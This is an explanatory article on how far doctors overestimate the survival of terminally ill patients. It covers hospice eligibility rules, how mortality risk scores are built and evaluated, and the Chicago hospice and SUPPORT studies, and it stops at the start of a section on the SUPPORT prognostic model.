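# Can Algorithmic Mortality Risk Scores Correct Doctors' Overoptimistic Survival Estimates for Terminally Ill Patients?

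## Background: survival estimates, palliative care and mortality risk scores

Doctors who treat people with incurable illness often have to judge how long a patient will live. Researchers call this a clinician prediction of survival, meaning a doctor's or nurse's own estimate of the time a patient has left or of the chance that the patient will be alive at a given date. Patients and families rely on these estimates when they weigh further treatment, put their affairs in order or decide when to say goodbye. Studies going back decades have found that clinicians tend to overestimate how long dying patients will live. This systematic overoptimism differs from random error, which makes predictions too long about as often as too short.

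A mortality risk score uses patient data to estimate the probability of death within a fixed period, commonly 180 days. Hospitals now compute these scores automatically from electronic health records, partly to counter doctors' optimism. A doctor who overestimates how long a patient will live may delay a palliative care referral or a conversation about the end of life until little time remains. Seeing the score might prompt the doctor to act sooner.

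### Two ways to state a prognosis

A prognosis can be a length of time, such as "about three months", or a probability, such as "a 40% chance of being alive in three months". Doctors mostly give lengths of time, while risk scores give probabilities. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* (Chu, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), a review for cancer specialists, listed ten recent studies of clinicians' predictions, nine of which had asked for a length of time.

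A doctor's survival estimate can be converted into a risk of death by a given date if survival follows a known curve. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, followed 102 patients with incurable cancer who were new to a Sydney clinic. Their survival closely fitted an exponential curve, in which half the patients are alive after one median survival time and a quarter after two. If the median is *m* months, the share still alive after *t* months is (1/2)^(*t*/*m*). A doctor who expects a typical survival of 12 months therefore implies a 71% chance of being alive at six months and a 29% risk of death by then. An estimate of "about a year" roughly agrees with a score of 30% risk of death within six months, although the score sounds far grimmer. The curve is only a guide, and Stockler and colleagues expected groups of very similar patients to follow a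 different one, with few early deaths and a steep fall in the middle.

In the same study, only 5% of patients died within a month of the date their oncologist had estimated, although the estimates were too long about as often as they were too short. Instead of a single figure, Stockler and colleagues advised doctors to give a range from half the expected median survival to double it, which should cover about half of similar patients.

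Comparing doctors with risk scores means judging two kinds of prediction, a length of survival and a probability of death, in different ways. A predicted length can be right or wrong for one patient, once someone decides how much error to allow. Many researchers accept a prediction within a third of the actual survival time, a rule that, as Chu and colleagues point out, allows an error of hours for a patient with days to live and weeks for a patient with months. A probability has to be checked across many patients. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of death within a month at 40%, that patient's death or survival doesn't show whether the estimate was right, but it can be checked by seeing whether about 40 of every 100 such patients die within the month.

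The same clinicians can look poor or excellent depending on how their accuracy is measured. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) analysed time-band and probability estimates for 1,833 palliative care patients with advanced cancer in England and Wales. When doctors had to choose among ten time bands, they picked the right one 32% of the time. Yet their average estimated probability of survival to 60 days was 43.1%, and 43.2% of patients survived that long. Comparing averages makes doctors look more accurate than they are, because overestimates for some patients cancel underestimates for others. The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging the squared gap between each patient's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for survival and 0 for death, so lower is better. Doctors scored 0.183 at 60 days. Giving every patient the group's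 average chance would have scored about 0.245, so the doctors could distinguish between patients more and less likely to survive, though far from perfectly.

The accuracy of yes-or-no survival predictions can be misleading when most patients survive the period in question. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) asked eight South Korean oncologists how many weeks each of 200 outpatients had left. A third of the estimates were accurate. When the estimates were treated as predictions of who would be alive at 12 weeks, 83% were correct. But only 37 patients died within 12 weeks, so predicting that everyone would survive would have been correct 81.5% of the time. The oncologists' estimates identified just 19 of the 37 patients who died.

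Instead of estimating survival in numbers, many clinicians ask themselves the "surprise question": would I be surprised if this patient died within the next year? The question prompts them to consider palliative care, but it predicts death unreliably. *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care* found internal inconsistencies in 55% of clinicians' responses, and clinicians have not agreed how unlikely a death must be to count as a surprise.

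### Palliative care, hospice and the six-month rule

Palliative care is specialist care for symptoms, distress and planning in serious illness. Hospice care is for people near death, and hospice teams also give palliative care. According to the American Cancer Society's *Hospice vs. Palliative Care*, a patient can have palliative care from diagnosis onwards, alongside treatment meant to cure or control the disease, whereas hospice begins after the patient chooses to stop such treatment. The distinction used to be less clear. According to *Palliative care or supportive care?*, the term "palliative care" dates from the 1970s, when it described hospice principles in hospital wards, and the World Health Organization at first confined it to patients whose disease no longer responded to curative treatment. Its 2002 definition called for early identification instead.

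In the United States, Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers mainly people over 65, pays for hospice only if doctors certify a life expectancy of six months or less. The Federal Register (2005) records that in 1990 regulators added the qualification "if the illness runs its normal course". The patient's own physician and one from the hospice normally both certify at the start. *Certification of terminal illness*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the certification to be based on the physician's clinical judgement and to include a written explanation specific to the patient, with no check boxes or standard wording. A mortality risk score could therefore inform the physician's judgement but not replace it.

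Patients who outlive the estimate can keep the benefit, which runs for two 90-day periods and then any number of 60-day periods, as long as a hospice physician still expects them to die within six months. The harder condition is that patients must give up Medicare coverage for any other treatment of the terminal illness.

The regulation does not specify a probability for "life expectancy". If the term means median survival, a patient with a life expectancy of six months has a 50% risk of dying within that time. Patients flagged by a score at a 30% risk typically live closer to a year, and many of them would not qualify for hospice. The flag is therefore better suited to prompting a palliative care referral or a conversation with the patient than to certifying the patient for hospice.

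Most hospice patients enroll late. MedPAC's *Hospice services* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that 52.9% of the Medicare beneficiaries who died in 2024 had used hospice, with a median stay of 19 days. Doctors' overoptimism and reluctance to give up treatment are both possible reasons, but length of stay alone cannot show how much each contributes.

*Understanding the Utility of Less Than Six-Month Prognosis Using Administrative Data* studied US nursing home residents with cancer. Of the residents whose records contained a prognosis of under six months, 78.9% entered hospice, compared with 52.3% of the rest, and their median hospice stay was 40 days, compared with 12. This doesn't show that the prognosis led to hospice enrollment, because a doctor may record it after the family has already chosen hospice.

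Palliative care has no such rule in Medicare law, but prognosis can still limit access to it. *Prognostic Models to Trigger Palliative Care Referrals in Heart Failure* notes that many palliative programmes use expected mortality as a hard cutoff, so an unclear estimate may keep a patient out.

### How a score is built

Developers build a mortality risk score from the records of patients whose outcomes are already known. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) describe how they built one at the University of Pennsylvania's health system (Penn). They took 26,525 adults who had visited its cancer clinics between February and July 2016 and chose one visit per patient at random. Only data from before that visit could serve as inputs.

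Next they recorded whether each patient died within 180 days of the visit, using dates of death from the health record and a federal file. In all, 1,065 patients (4.0%) had died. Designers choose the length of this period, called the prediction window, to suit their purpose. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 studies and found windows ranging from under 30 days to more than a year.

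The Penn score used age, sex, diagnosis codes, laboratory results and some electrocardiogram data. The team counted how often each of 31 conditions appeared in a patient's whole record and in the latest 180 days. For each of the 100 most common laboratory tests, they used values such as the first, last, lowest and highest result, and replaced missing results with the median. After they removed inputs that added nothing or duplicated others, 559 remained. Some scores also use vital signs, such as blood pressure, or the text of clinicians' notes. Notes were part of the main data source in 23 of the studies that Zaidi and colleagues reviewed.

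To fit the model, a computer then searches for the combination of inputs that best matches the known outcomes. Logistic regression, the simplest method Penn tried, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The team also fitted two models made of decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. In all three models, the latest level of albumin, a blood protein that tends to be low in severe illness, was among the most informative inputs.

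A flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data as well as real ones, so Parikh and colleagues fitted their models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. But those test patients came from the same clinics in the same months, so the test doesn't show how well a score will work in another hospital or a later year. Most of the studies in Zaidi and colleagues' review (80 of 121) had also tested a model only on the developers' own data, and 21 had reached prospective or clinical use.

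The finished model produces a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a patient. For a trial run in one practice, the Penn team's clinicians chose 30%, and the doctor received a list of patients at or above that threshold. In later use, according to *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization*, the system produced new predictions every Thursday.

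### Measuring how good a score is

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 die within 180 days. A score gives 30 of the 1,000 patients a 70% risk of death, 70 a 40% risk, 150 a 20% risk and the other 750 a 2.8% risk. In those four groups, 21, 28, 30 and 21 patients die, respectively.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. This score is calibrated by construction. Of the 30 patients with a predicted risk of 70%, 21 died, as did 28 of the 70 with a predicted risk of 40%, and the lower-risk groups match in the same way.

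Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who die above those who survive. The usual measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The invented group contains 90,000 pairs, and the score ranks about 83% of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

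A score can rank patients well and still give wrong probabilities. If a programming error halved every risk in the example, the order of patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but patients with a stated 20% risk would die 40% of the time, and a 30% threshold would flag 30 patients instead of 100. Penn's models had a milder version of this problem. Gradient boosting and logistic regression had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.87 and 0.86, but to flag the same 2% of patients the team had to set the threshold at 15% for gradient boosting, which understated risk, and at 33% for logistic regression. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, advises against using a model in the clinic, even one with a high AUROC, if it is poorly calibrated and brings no net benefit.

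Sensitivity is the share of patients who die that the score flagged beforehand. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do die within the period. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who die | Deaths missed | False flags | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 21 | 79 | 9 | 21% | 70% |
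| 30% | 100 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 49% | 49% |
| 15% | 250 | 79 | 21 | 171 | 79% | 32% |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 15% finds 58 more of the patients who will die, but it also produces 162 more false flags. The best threshold depends on what a flag leads to. A false flag takes up some of a doctor's time, and perhaps makes the doctor less patient with the score, if it merely prompts them to consider a conversation, but it could cause a patient's death if it led to the withdrawal of treatment.

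Positive predictive value also falls when death is rarer, even if the score's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. With 40 deaths per 1,000 patients, as at Penn, and the rates in the 30% row, about a quarter of flagged patients would die.

### What the doctor believes, says and does

A good score still has to work through a doctor. It might correct what the doctor believes, what the doctor tells the patient, or what the doctor does, but overoptimism strictly concerns belief. A doctor who privately expects a patient to live three months, but talks to them only about the next round of chemotherapy, has no overoptimism for a score to correct.

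What doctors tell patients can differ widely from what they believe. Chu and colleagues cite research in which clinicians joined patients in false optimism, or moved on to treatment options after missing hints that a patient wanted to talk. Stockler's group examined recordings of 118 first consultations between oncologists and patients with incurable cancer. About half of the patients heard something about life expectancy, and a third heard a number.

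Some patients prefer not to know their prognosis, though, so a doctor's silence is not always a failure. In a Dutch survey of 524 patients, *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, between 25% and 31% did not want a general estimate of life expectancy or a figure for their risk of death. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* reports that about half of patients with advanced cancer do not know their prognosis, and some of them will have chosen not to.

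Even when clinicians believe a prognosis, they may not act on it. In Penn's trial run, clinicians reviewed 171 patients whom the score had flagged and judged 100 suitable for a conversation about goals and end-of-life preferences. The average predicted risk was almost the same for the patients they accepted (67%) as for the others (64%). The clinicians either doubted some of the numbers or considered something besides the risk of death, such as what they had already discussed with the patient.

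Studies of risk scores therefore differ in what they can show. Some experiments give doctors a written case, ask for a survival estimate, show them a score and ask again. These measure only whether the score changes doctors' beliefs, since there is no real patient to inform or treat. Trials that count referrals or recorded conversations measure what doctors do. If the count rises, doctors may have revised their estimates, but a reminder, or a referral that goes ahead unless the doctor opts out, could also raise it without making their estimates any less optimistic.

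## The Chicago hospice study: how far doctors overestimate survival

Much of the case that doctors are too optimistic about dying patients rests on a Chicago study, *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*. Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked doctors who had just referred a patient to hospice how long the patient would live, then recorded when the patient died.

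Five outpatient hospice programmes reported every patient they admitted during 130 consecutive days in 1996 to the researchers, who then telephoned the referring doctors for a four-minute survey. The doctors gave their estimates to the researchers, not the patients, so they had one less reason to soften them.

The hospices admitted 767 patients, but 51 died before the researchers heard of them, and another 66 died before the researchers reached their doctors. Others were left out because they did not meet the entry criteria, their doctor refused or could not be found, or no date of death was available. That left 468 patients and 343 doctors. About two-thirds of the patients had cancer, and the typical patient spent more than half the day in bed.

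Median survival was 24 days. Christakis and Lamont divided each patient's actual survival by the predicted survival and called the prediction accurate if the result was between 0.67 and 1.33. By that rule, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short. Counting predictions as accurate when patients lived between half and twice the predicted time raised accuracy only to 34%, and 55% of predictions were still too long. 46% of patients died at least a month before the doctor expected, and 13% at least a month after.

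### Where the factor of 5.3 comes from

Christakis and Lamont also reported that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. Similar figures still circulate, such as the factor of three to five cited on the palliative care podcast GeriPal. Taken literally, a factor of 5.3 means that a patient whose doctor expects six months will live about five weeks.

The researchers calculated the factor by dividing each patient's predicted survival by their actual survival and averaging the results. A patient who dies within days can produce a very large ratio, but a patient who outlives the prediction cannot lower the average much, because no ratio can fall below zero.

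The mean ratio of predicted to actual survival can be well above 1 even when a doctor underestimates total survival. Suppose a doctor predicts 30, 60 and 90 days for three patients, who live 3, 60 and 180 days. The ratios are 10, 1 and 0.5, and their mean is 3.8. The doctor was too optimistic about the first patient, right about the second and too pessimistic about the third, and predicted a total of 180 days when the patients lived 243.

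Early deaths had the same effect on the Chicago average. The mean ratio was about 8 for the 251 patients who died within 30 days. It was 0.7 for the 38 who lived more than 180 days, so their predicted survival was too short on average. The patients who died within 30 days were just over half of the total but accounted for about four-fifths of the sum of the ratios. Without them, the mean ratio would have been 2.2.

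Even an unbiased doctor would do badly on this measure. Suppose a doctor predicted 24 days, the group's true median, for every patient, and survival followed the exponential curve that fitted the Sydney patients of Stockler and colleagues. Half of the patients would die sooner than predicted and half later. The mean ratio of predicted to actual survival would still be above 2, because the few patients who died in the first days would have very high ratios.

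Medians give a steadier comparison because a few very early deaths barely change them. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) lists the median prediction in the Chicago study as 77 days, about three times the median survival. This bias is large, but well below the headline factor.

Doctors could not have fixed their predictions by dividing them all by the same number. Colin Murray Parkes, who had reported the same optimism in 1972, pointed out in a commentary published with the Chicago study that halving every prediction would have made them only marginally more accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so correcting the bias would still leave a lot of random error. Parkes wanted doctors to stop guessing and use short prognostic scales based on symptoms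 and physical function.

### How good could a doctor be?

Survival varies so much that no single number can be close for most patients, so an accuracy of 20% is less dismal than it sounds. Stockler and colleagues calculated that on an exponential curve only 28% of patients live between 0.67 and 1.5 times the median. The Chicago study's range for an accurate prediction is slightly narrower and would include 23% of patients on the same curve. A doctor who knew the exact median but could not tell which patients would live longer would therefore be accurate for 23% of patients, predict too long a survival for 37% and too short a survival for 40%.

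The Chicago doctors' 20% is close to that benchmark, which is unimpressive, since doctors who had examined their patients should have been able to distinguish some who would die sooner from those who would live longer. The evidence of overoptimism is the direction of their errors. They made nearly four predictions that were too long for every one that was too short, whereas an unbiased doctor would have made slightly more that were too short than too long.

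### Patients the study could not include

Every patient in the study had already entered hospice, and under the Medicare rule doctors refer patients they expect to die within six months. The study would therefore have missed most patients whose doctors expected them to live longer, although 55 of the 468 predictions were for more than 180 days. Some of the missing patients must have died within weeks and others lived as long as their doctors expected, so the study left out both overestimates and accurate predictions. The 63% describes predictions made at hospice referral and can't be applied to everyone with an incurable illness.

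A ceiling on predicted survival, taken by itself, should make doctors look more pessimistic than they are, because it excludes the patients with the longest predictions and includes those wrongly expected to die soon. The Chicago doctors were optimistic despite this. The timing of referral can make doctors look more optimistic. If they wait until a patient's decline is obvious, hospices fill with people who have days or weeks left, for whom a small error in days is a large error in proportion. For example, a doctor who expects four weeks when the patient has two has overestimated survival by a factor of two.

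The results also leave out 117 patients who died before the researchers could ask their doctors about them, including 66 whose doctors the researchers reached too late. Some of these doctors surely knew that death was hours away, but others would have added to the overestimates.

### Doctors who knew the patient well

Christakis and Lamont found few doctor or patient characteristics associated with error, but more experienced doctors were more accurate. Doctors in the top quarter for years in practice had 63% lower odds than other doctors of overestimating survival rather than predicting it accurately, and 78% lower odds of underestimating it.

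The result that drew the most comment was that doctors were more likely to be wrong the longer they had known the patient and the more recently they had met. Christakis and Lamont suggested that doctors with less contact might have less personal investment in the outcome, and advised seeking second opinions. In another commentary printed with the study, Julia Smith wrote that doctors who become attached to their patients "hate to admit that death is near".

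The study links familiarity with more error, but it gives much less support to the idea that attachment to patients makes doctors optimistic. In the figure that Christakis and Lamont quote, each extra year of the doctor's relationship with the patient went with a 12% rise in the odds of a prediction that was too short. Doctors whose predictions were too short had also examined the patient more recently, 7.5 days earlier on average, compared with 13.8 days for those whose predictions were too long and 19.5 days for those who were accurate.

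Later work has not clearly confirmed even that. White and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Gwilliam and colleagues in which accuracy did not depend on how long the clinician had known the patient, and nurses who had assessed the patient within the previous 24 hours were more accurate than other nurses. Of the 17 studies in the review that compared groups of clinicians, seven found no difference between the groups.

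### Other measurements

White and colleagues gathered 42 studies with more than 12,000 survival estimates. In 17 of the studies, clinicians had predicted a length of time, and the review compares the median prediction with the median survival. Two of these studies reported two sets of predictions, so there were 19 comparisons. The predictions were too long in 14 of them, by up to 93 days, and too short in five. When the figures were pooled, the median prediction was 44 days and the median survival was 25, an overestimate of a little under twofold, but White and colleagues warned that the studies differed too much for a pooled figure to mean much.

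The review's largest underestimate, 86 days, is doubtful. It comes from a study of 739 patients. According to the review's main table, their doctors predicted a median survival of 25 days, and the patients lived a median of 111. But another of the review's tables describes those doctors as overly optimistic, and so does *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer*, so the two medians may have been swapped. In the other four comparisons where doctors underestimated survival, their predictions were short by two weeks or less.

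A study from Rotterdam shows how doctors can overestimate survival when they hardly distinguish between patients. Hoesseini, Offerman and colleagues (2020), in *Physicians' clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, compared predictions with survival for 191 patients with incurable head or neck cancer. Head and neck surgeons made most of the predictions, within three weeks of the visit at which the patient learned the disease was incurable. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 25% of actual survival or within two weeks of it. Of the predictions, 59% were too long, 18% were correct and 23% were too short.

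The doctors' median prediction was the same, 20 weeks, for patients whose survival they overestimated, those they got right and those they underestimated. These groups lived a median of 6, 23 and 35 weeks, respectively. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.04, close to zero. The doctors seem to have given most patients a standard figure, which was too high, since median survival in the whole group was 12 weeks.

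Hoesseini and colleagues suspect that the doctors were relying on an earlier report of an average survival of five months, from a group that included fewer patients with other severe illnesses. The figure may also have misled them because it was a mean, which a few long survivors pull above the median. If survival follows an exponential curve, 63% of patients die before the mean survival time, so a doctor who quotes the true mean to everyone will be too optimistic about most patients, even without wishful thinking.

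The largest comparison of survival predictions across professions comes from Edmonton, Canada. In *Multidisciplinary clinical prediction of survival of patients attending Palliative Radiation Oncology*, Shahzad, Baracos and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,776 predictions that doctors, nurses, pharmacists and others made between 2010 and 2014 for 944 patients with advanced cancer, all of whom had since died. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 30 days or 30% of actual survival. By this generous standard, 31% of predictions were correct, 47% were too long and 22% were too short. The median prediction was 180 days, and the median survival was 122 days.

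Every profession tended to overestimate survival, but by very different amounts. Palliative care doctors predicted a median of 120 days for patients who lived 91, and 41% of their predictions were correct. Pharmacists predicted a year for patients who lived 152 days, and 21% of their predictions were correct. Nine of the 47 patients who died within two weeks of the visit had been predicted to live six months or more, and radiation oncologists made eight of those nine predictions.

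In studies of oncologists whose patients had longer to live, the estimates were imprecise but not biased. In a Sydney study by Stockler and colleagues, exactly half of the patients lived at least as long as their oncologist had estimated. Of the estimates, 29% were within a third of actual survival, 35% were too long and 39% were too short. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) In a later Australian study, *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022) found much the same with 33 oncologists and 222 patients. After allowing for patients still alive, 54% outlived the estimate, and 27% of the estimates were precise by a similar rule.

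In the South Korean study of 200 outpatients, Kim and colleagues found that 43.5% of the oncologists' survival estimates were too short and 23% were too long. The entry rules help explain this pessimism. Oncologists could enrol only patients they expected to live less than a year, which excluded many potential overestimates, and 64 of the 200 then lived longer than a year. Kim and colleagues also suggest that newer drugs had lengthened survival faster than the oncologists had adjusted their expectations.

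The five studies that sorted every prediction in this way line up roughly by how long the patients had to live, although their rules for accuracy differ somewhat:

| Study | Mostly predicted by | Median survival | Too long | Accurate | Too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christakis and Lamont | Referring doctors of all kinds | 24 days | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| Hoesseini and colleagues | Head and neck surgeons | 12 weeks | 59% | 18% | 23% |
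| Shahzad and colleagues | Eleven professions | 4 months | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| Kim and colleagues | Oncologists | 7.6 months | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| Stockler and colleagues | Oncologists | 12 months | 35% | 29% | 39% |

One possible explanation is that doctors do not vary their estimates enough from patient to patient. A doctor who tends to think in terms of a few months will overestimate survival for a patient with three weeks to live and underestimate it for one with two years. Another explanation, from Stockler and colleagues, is that the Chicago study included many generalists who saw little advanced cancer. The wording of the question may matter too. The Australian oncologists had to estimate the median survival of a group of similar patients, which directs attention to statistics, whereas the Chicago doctors had to say how long one particular person would live. Stockler and colleagues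 accepted that their oncologists might have answered the Chicago question differently.

Researchers were already debating doctors' optimism before the Chicago results appeared. In *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, a 1999 reply to an article by Lamont and Christakis, Zhong and Lynn denied that doctors were systematically optimistic. They used data on 1,757 cancer patients from SUPPORT, a large US study of seriously ill people in hospital, in which 484 doctors had estimated the patients' chances of surviving two and six months. On average, the estimates almost exactly matched actual survival. Doctors who disagreed with the study's statistical model were as likely to be more pessimistic than the model as more optimistic.

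Averages hide errors about individual patients, but overoptimism is an error in the average, so this was a fair test of it. Zhong and Lynn suggested that doctors might make proportionally larger errors when patients are very close to death, and might do better when they estimate the risk of death instead of survival time. The table above is consistent with the first suggestion. The probability estimates that Stone and colleagues collected support the second, since on average they matched survival to 60 days. In intensive care, doctors can be too pessimistic.

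In the Korean study, patients whose survival the oncologists overestimated lived a median of 2.1 months and had been visibly sicker at the start. They reported more pain, breathlessness and nausea than the other patients, and their average score for loss of appetite was 68 out of 100, against about 40 for the rest. So the patients themselves had supplied some of the information that might have corrected the estimates. The oncologists' more confident estimates were no more accurate than their less confident ones.

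### What doctors would tell the patient

A doctor who believes a patient has two months to live may tell the patient three. Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, measured this gap for the cancer patients from the same Chicago hospices. Early in the telephone survey, the interviewer asked each doctor for a best estimate of the patient's survival, and twenty questions later asked what estimate the doctor would give if the patient or family insisted on one.

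Doctors gave the researchers survival estimates for 300 patients. They would have given 37% of these patients the same figure, 40.3% a different one, and 22.7% no figure at all. Of the 121 different figures, 85 were longer than the doctor's real estimate, typically by a month, and 36 were shorter.

Patients lived a median of 26 days. Doctors' own median estimate was 75 days, and the median estimate they would have given patients was 90. Doctors therefore overestimated survival by about 49 days, and softening the news would have added another 15. The 15-day figure is rough because the 90-day median leaves out patients who would have been given no number. Seeing a risk score could in principle reduce only the error in doctors' own estimates.

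The doctors were describing a hypothetical conversation, and some may have forgotten the figure they had given two minutes earlier. But forgetting should have produced longer and shorter figures about equally often, and the longer ones were more than twice as common.

Doctors who were less than 50% confident in their estimate had more than four times the odds of preferring to give no figure over giving their real one. If uncertainty stops doctors from giving a figure, a score that they trusted might lead more of them to give one. But the most experienced quarter of doctors, who were the most accurate group in the wider Chicago study, also had nearly three times the odds of preferring to give no figure. Lamont and Christakis thought that these doctors might have learned not to trust predictions, or might have trained at a time when doctors often withheld even the diagnosis.

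Smith described one of her own cases, in which both hope and reluctance to speak kept her from raising the question of resuscitation. A woman in her 60s with advanced breast cancer came into hospital with bleeding from the stomach. Smith thought the bleeding could be reversed, and she did not want to frighten the patient. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put her on a breathing tube and moved her to intensive care. Her husband was angry that she had received such treatment, and the next day he and Smith agreed to stop it.

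### Does optimism delay hospice?

Christakis and Lamont argued that doctors' overoptimism helps explain late referral to hospice. Doctors say patients should ideally have three months of hospice care before death, but patients typically got about one month.

The Chicago figures allow a rough check of this argument. At referral, the median predicted survival was 77 days, close to the three-month ideal, but the median actual survival was 24 days. If the doctors told the researchers what they really believed, many of them thought they were referring patients early enough, and misjudgement accounts for most of the shortfall from three months.

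But for 150 of the 468 patients, nearly a third, the doctor predicted 30 days or less. These doctors knew they were referring late by their profession's standard. Earlier overoptimism could still have caused the delay, since a doctor who in January expected a patient to live another year may have had no reason to act until the patient collapsed in March. The survey can't show whether this happened, because it recorded only what doctors thought on the day of referral.

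In *Physician Factors in the Timing of Cancer Patient Referral to Hospice* (2002), Lamont and Christakis returned to the cancer patients and reported that those whose doctors had predicted survival accurately lived about 20 days longer in hospice than those whose doctors had been wrong. They took this as evidence that inaccurate prognosis shortens hospice stays.

The comparison is partly circular. If every doctor predicted 75 days, the accurate predictions would by definition be those for patients who lived between about 50 and 100 days, and most of the inaccurate ones would be for patients who died sooner. The patients with accurate predictions would therefore live longer in hospice even if doctors' estimates had no effect on when patients were referred.

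*Palliative Care Clinician Overestimation of Survival in Advanced Cancer* (Gramling, Gajary-Coots and colleagues, 2019) was better suited to studying hospice use, because not all of its patients had entered hospice. Palliative care clinicians estimated survival for 230 people in hospital with advanced cancer, choosing among five time bands. They were right 41% of the time, and 85% of their errors were overestimates. Among patients who died within the six months of follow-up, those whose survival had been overestimated had 60% lower odds of using hospice, and those who did enrol tended to enrol later.

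Patients' stated treatment preferences did not explain the difference, which counts against the idea that those whose survival was overestimated wanted to continue treating the disease. Clinicians also had nearly four times the odds of overestimating survival when the patient was Black or Latino, so any harm from overestimates may affect these patients more. However, the 95% confidence interval for hospice use runs from a 1% to an 84% reduction in the odds. Some of the circularity also remains, because a patient who dies sooner than expected has had less time to enrol.

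Overestimates may also lead to more treatment near death, but the evidence for that is thin. Sborov, Giaretta and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Accuracy of Survival Predictions on Quality of End-of-Life Care*, studied patients who died within a year of enrolling in a study of radiotherapy for advanced cancer. Patients whose oncologist had expected them to live more than two years had about two and a half times the odds of aggressive care at the end of life as those whose oncologist had correctly predicted death within the year. Only 23 of the 467 predictions were that optimistic, and those patients may have looked fitter and received more treatment for that reason. Patients predicted to live 12 to 18 months had almost exactly the same odds as those with a correct prediction, according to The ASCO Post's *Impact of Survival Predictions on Aggressive End-of-Life Care*.

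Together, these studies make it plausible that overoptimism delays some referrals. They can't show how many, because none of them tested whether changing a doctor's estimate affected the referral.

Payment rules are a serious alternative explanation for short hospice stays. In the 2002 analysis, oncologists' patients spent 18 fewer days in hospice than the patients of general internists and geriatricians. Yet in the wider Chicago study, oncologists' predictions were, if anything, slightly more often accurate (23% against 17%). Hospices discouraged expensive treatments such as chemotherapy and radiotherapy, even to relieve symptoms, and Lamont and Christakis suggested that oncologists' patients therefore gave up more options by entering hospice than internists' patients did. They pointed to Italy, where medicine was less sensitive to cost and patients referred by oncologists lived about as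 long after referral as those referred by generalists.

Habit is another cause of late referral. Smith observed that in cancer care the end of chemotherapy usually marks the start of the terminal phase. A doctor who waits for that signal, or who thinks palliative care is only for the last days, will refer late however accurate the prognosis. The 150 patients with predictions of a month or less fit this pattern. Zhong and Lynn noted that where the SUPPORT patients died depended strikingly on how many hospital beds the area had. They doubted that better prognostic information would change care, and preferred to cut the supply of ineffective treatment directly. MedPAC's figure for 2024, a median hospice stay of 19 days, does not suggest that the problem has eased.

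Patients' wishes are harder to measure from hospice records. Zhong and Lynn reported that SUPPORT patients with cancer generally overestimated their survival, and that those who believed they had at least a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort to longer life. A patient's belief about the future can therefore matter a good deal even if it is imprecise. In the Chicago cancer group, doctors described 87% of patients as accepting the referral to hospice, but the sample did not include people who had refused one or whose doctors had not dared to suggest it.

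## The SUPPORT trial: giving hospital doctors computed prognoses in the 1990s

A few years before the Chicago survey, researchers at five American teaching hospitals tested whether better prognostic information would change what doctors did. They called the project SUPPORT, short for Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments. The researchers computed survival estimates for seriously ill patients, gave the estimates to the patients' doctors and assigned a nurse to encourage discussion. According to GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 years later* (2010), the project cost $29 million and had no effect on care.

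Knaus and Lynn (2020) describe the study's two phases in its official data archive entry, *Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatment*. From June 1989 to June 1991, the researchers observed 4,301 patients without intervening. From January 1992 to January 1994, they ran a randomised trial with another 4,804. Every patient had at least one of nine conditions: acute respiratory failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, heart failure, liver disease, coma, colon cancer, lung cancer, or multiple organ failure with either cancer or sepsis. Of all the patients, 47% died within six months.

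### The observational phase

In *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995), observers found that only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least 10 days in intensive care. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

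Doctors may have written do-not-resuscitate orders late because they did not expect the patient to die soon, or because they expected it but waited. The researchers designed the trial to address both problems by giving doctors a computed prognosis and having a nurse start the conversation about end-of-life care.

### The prognostic model

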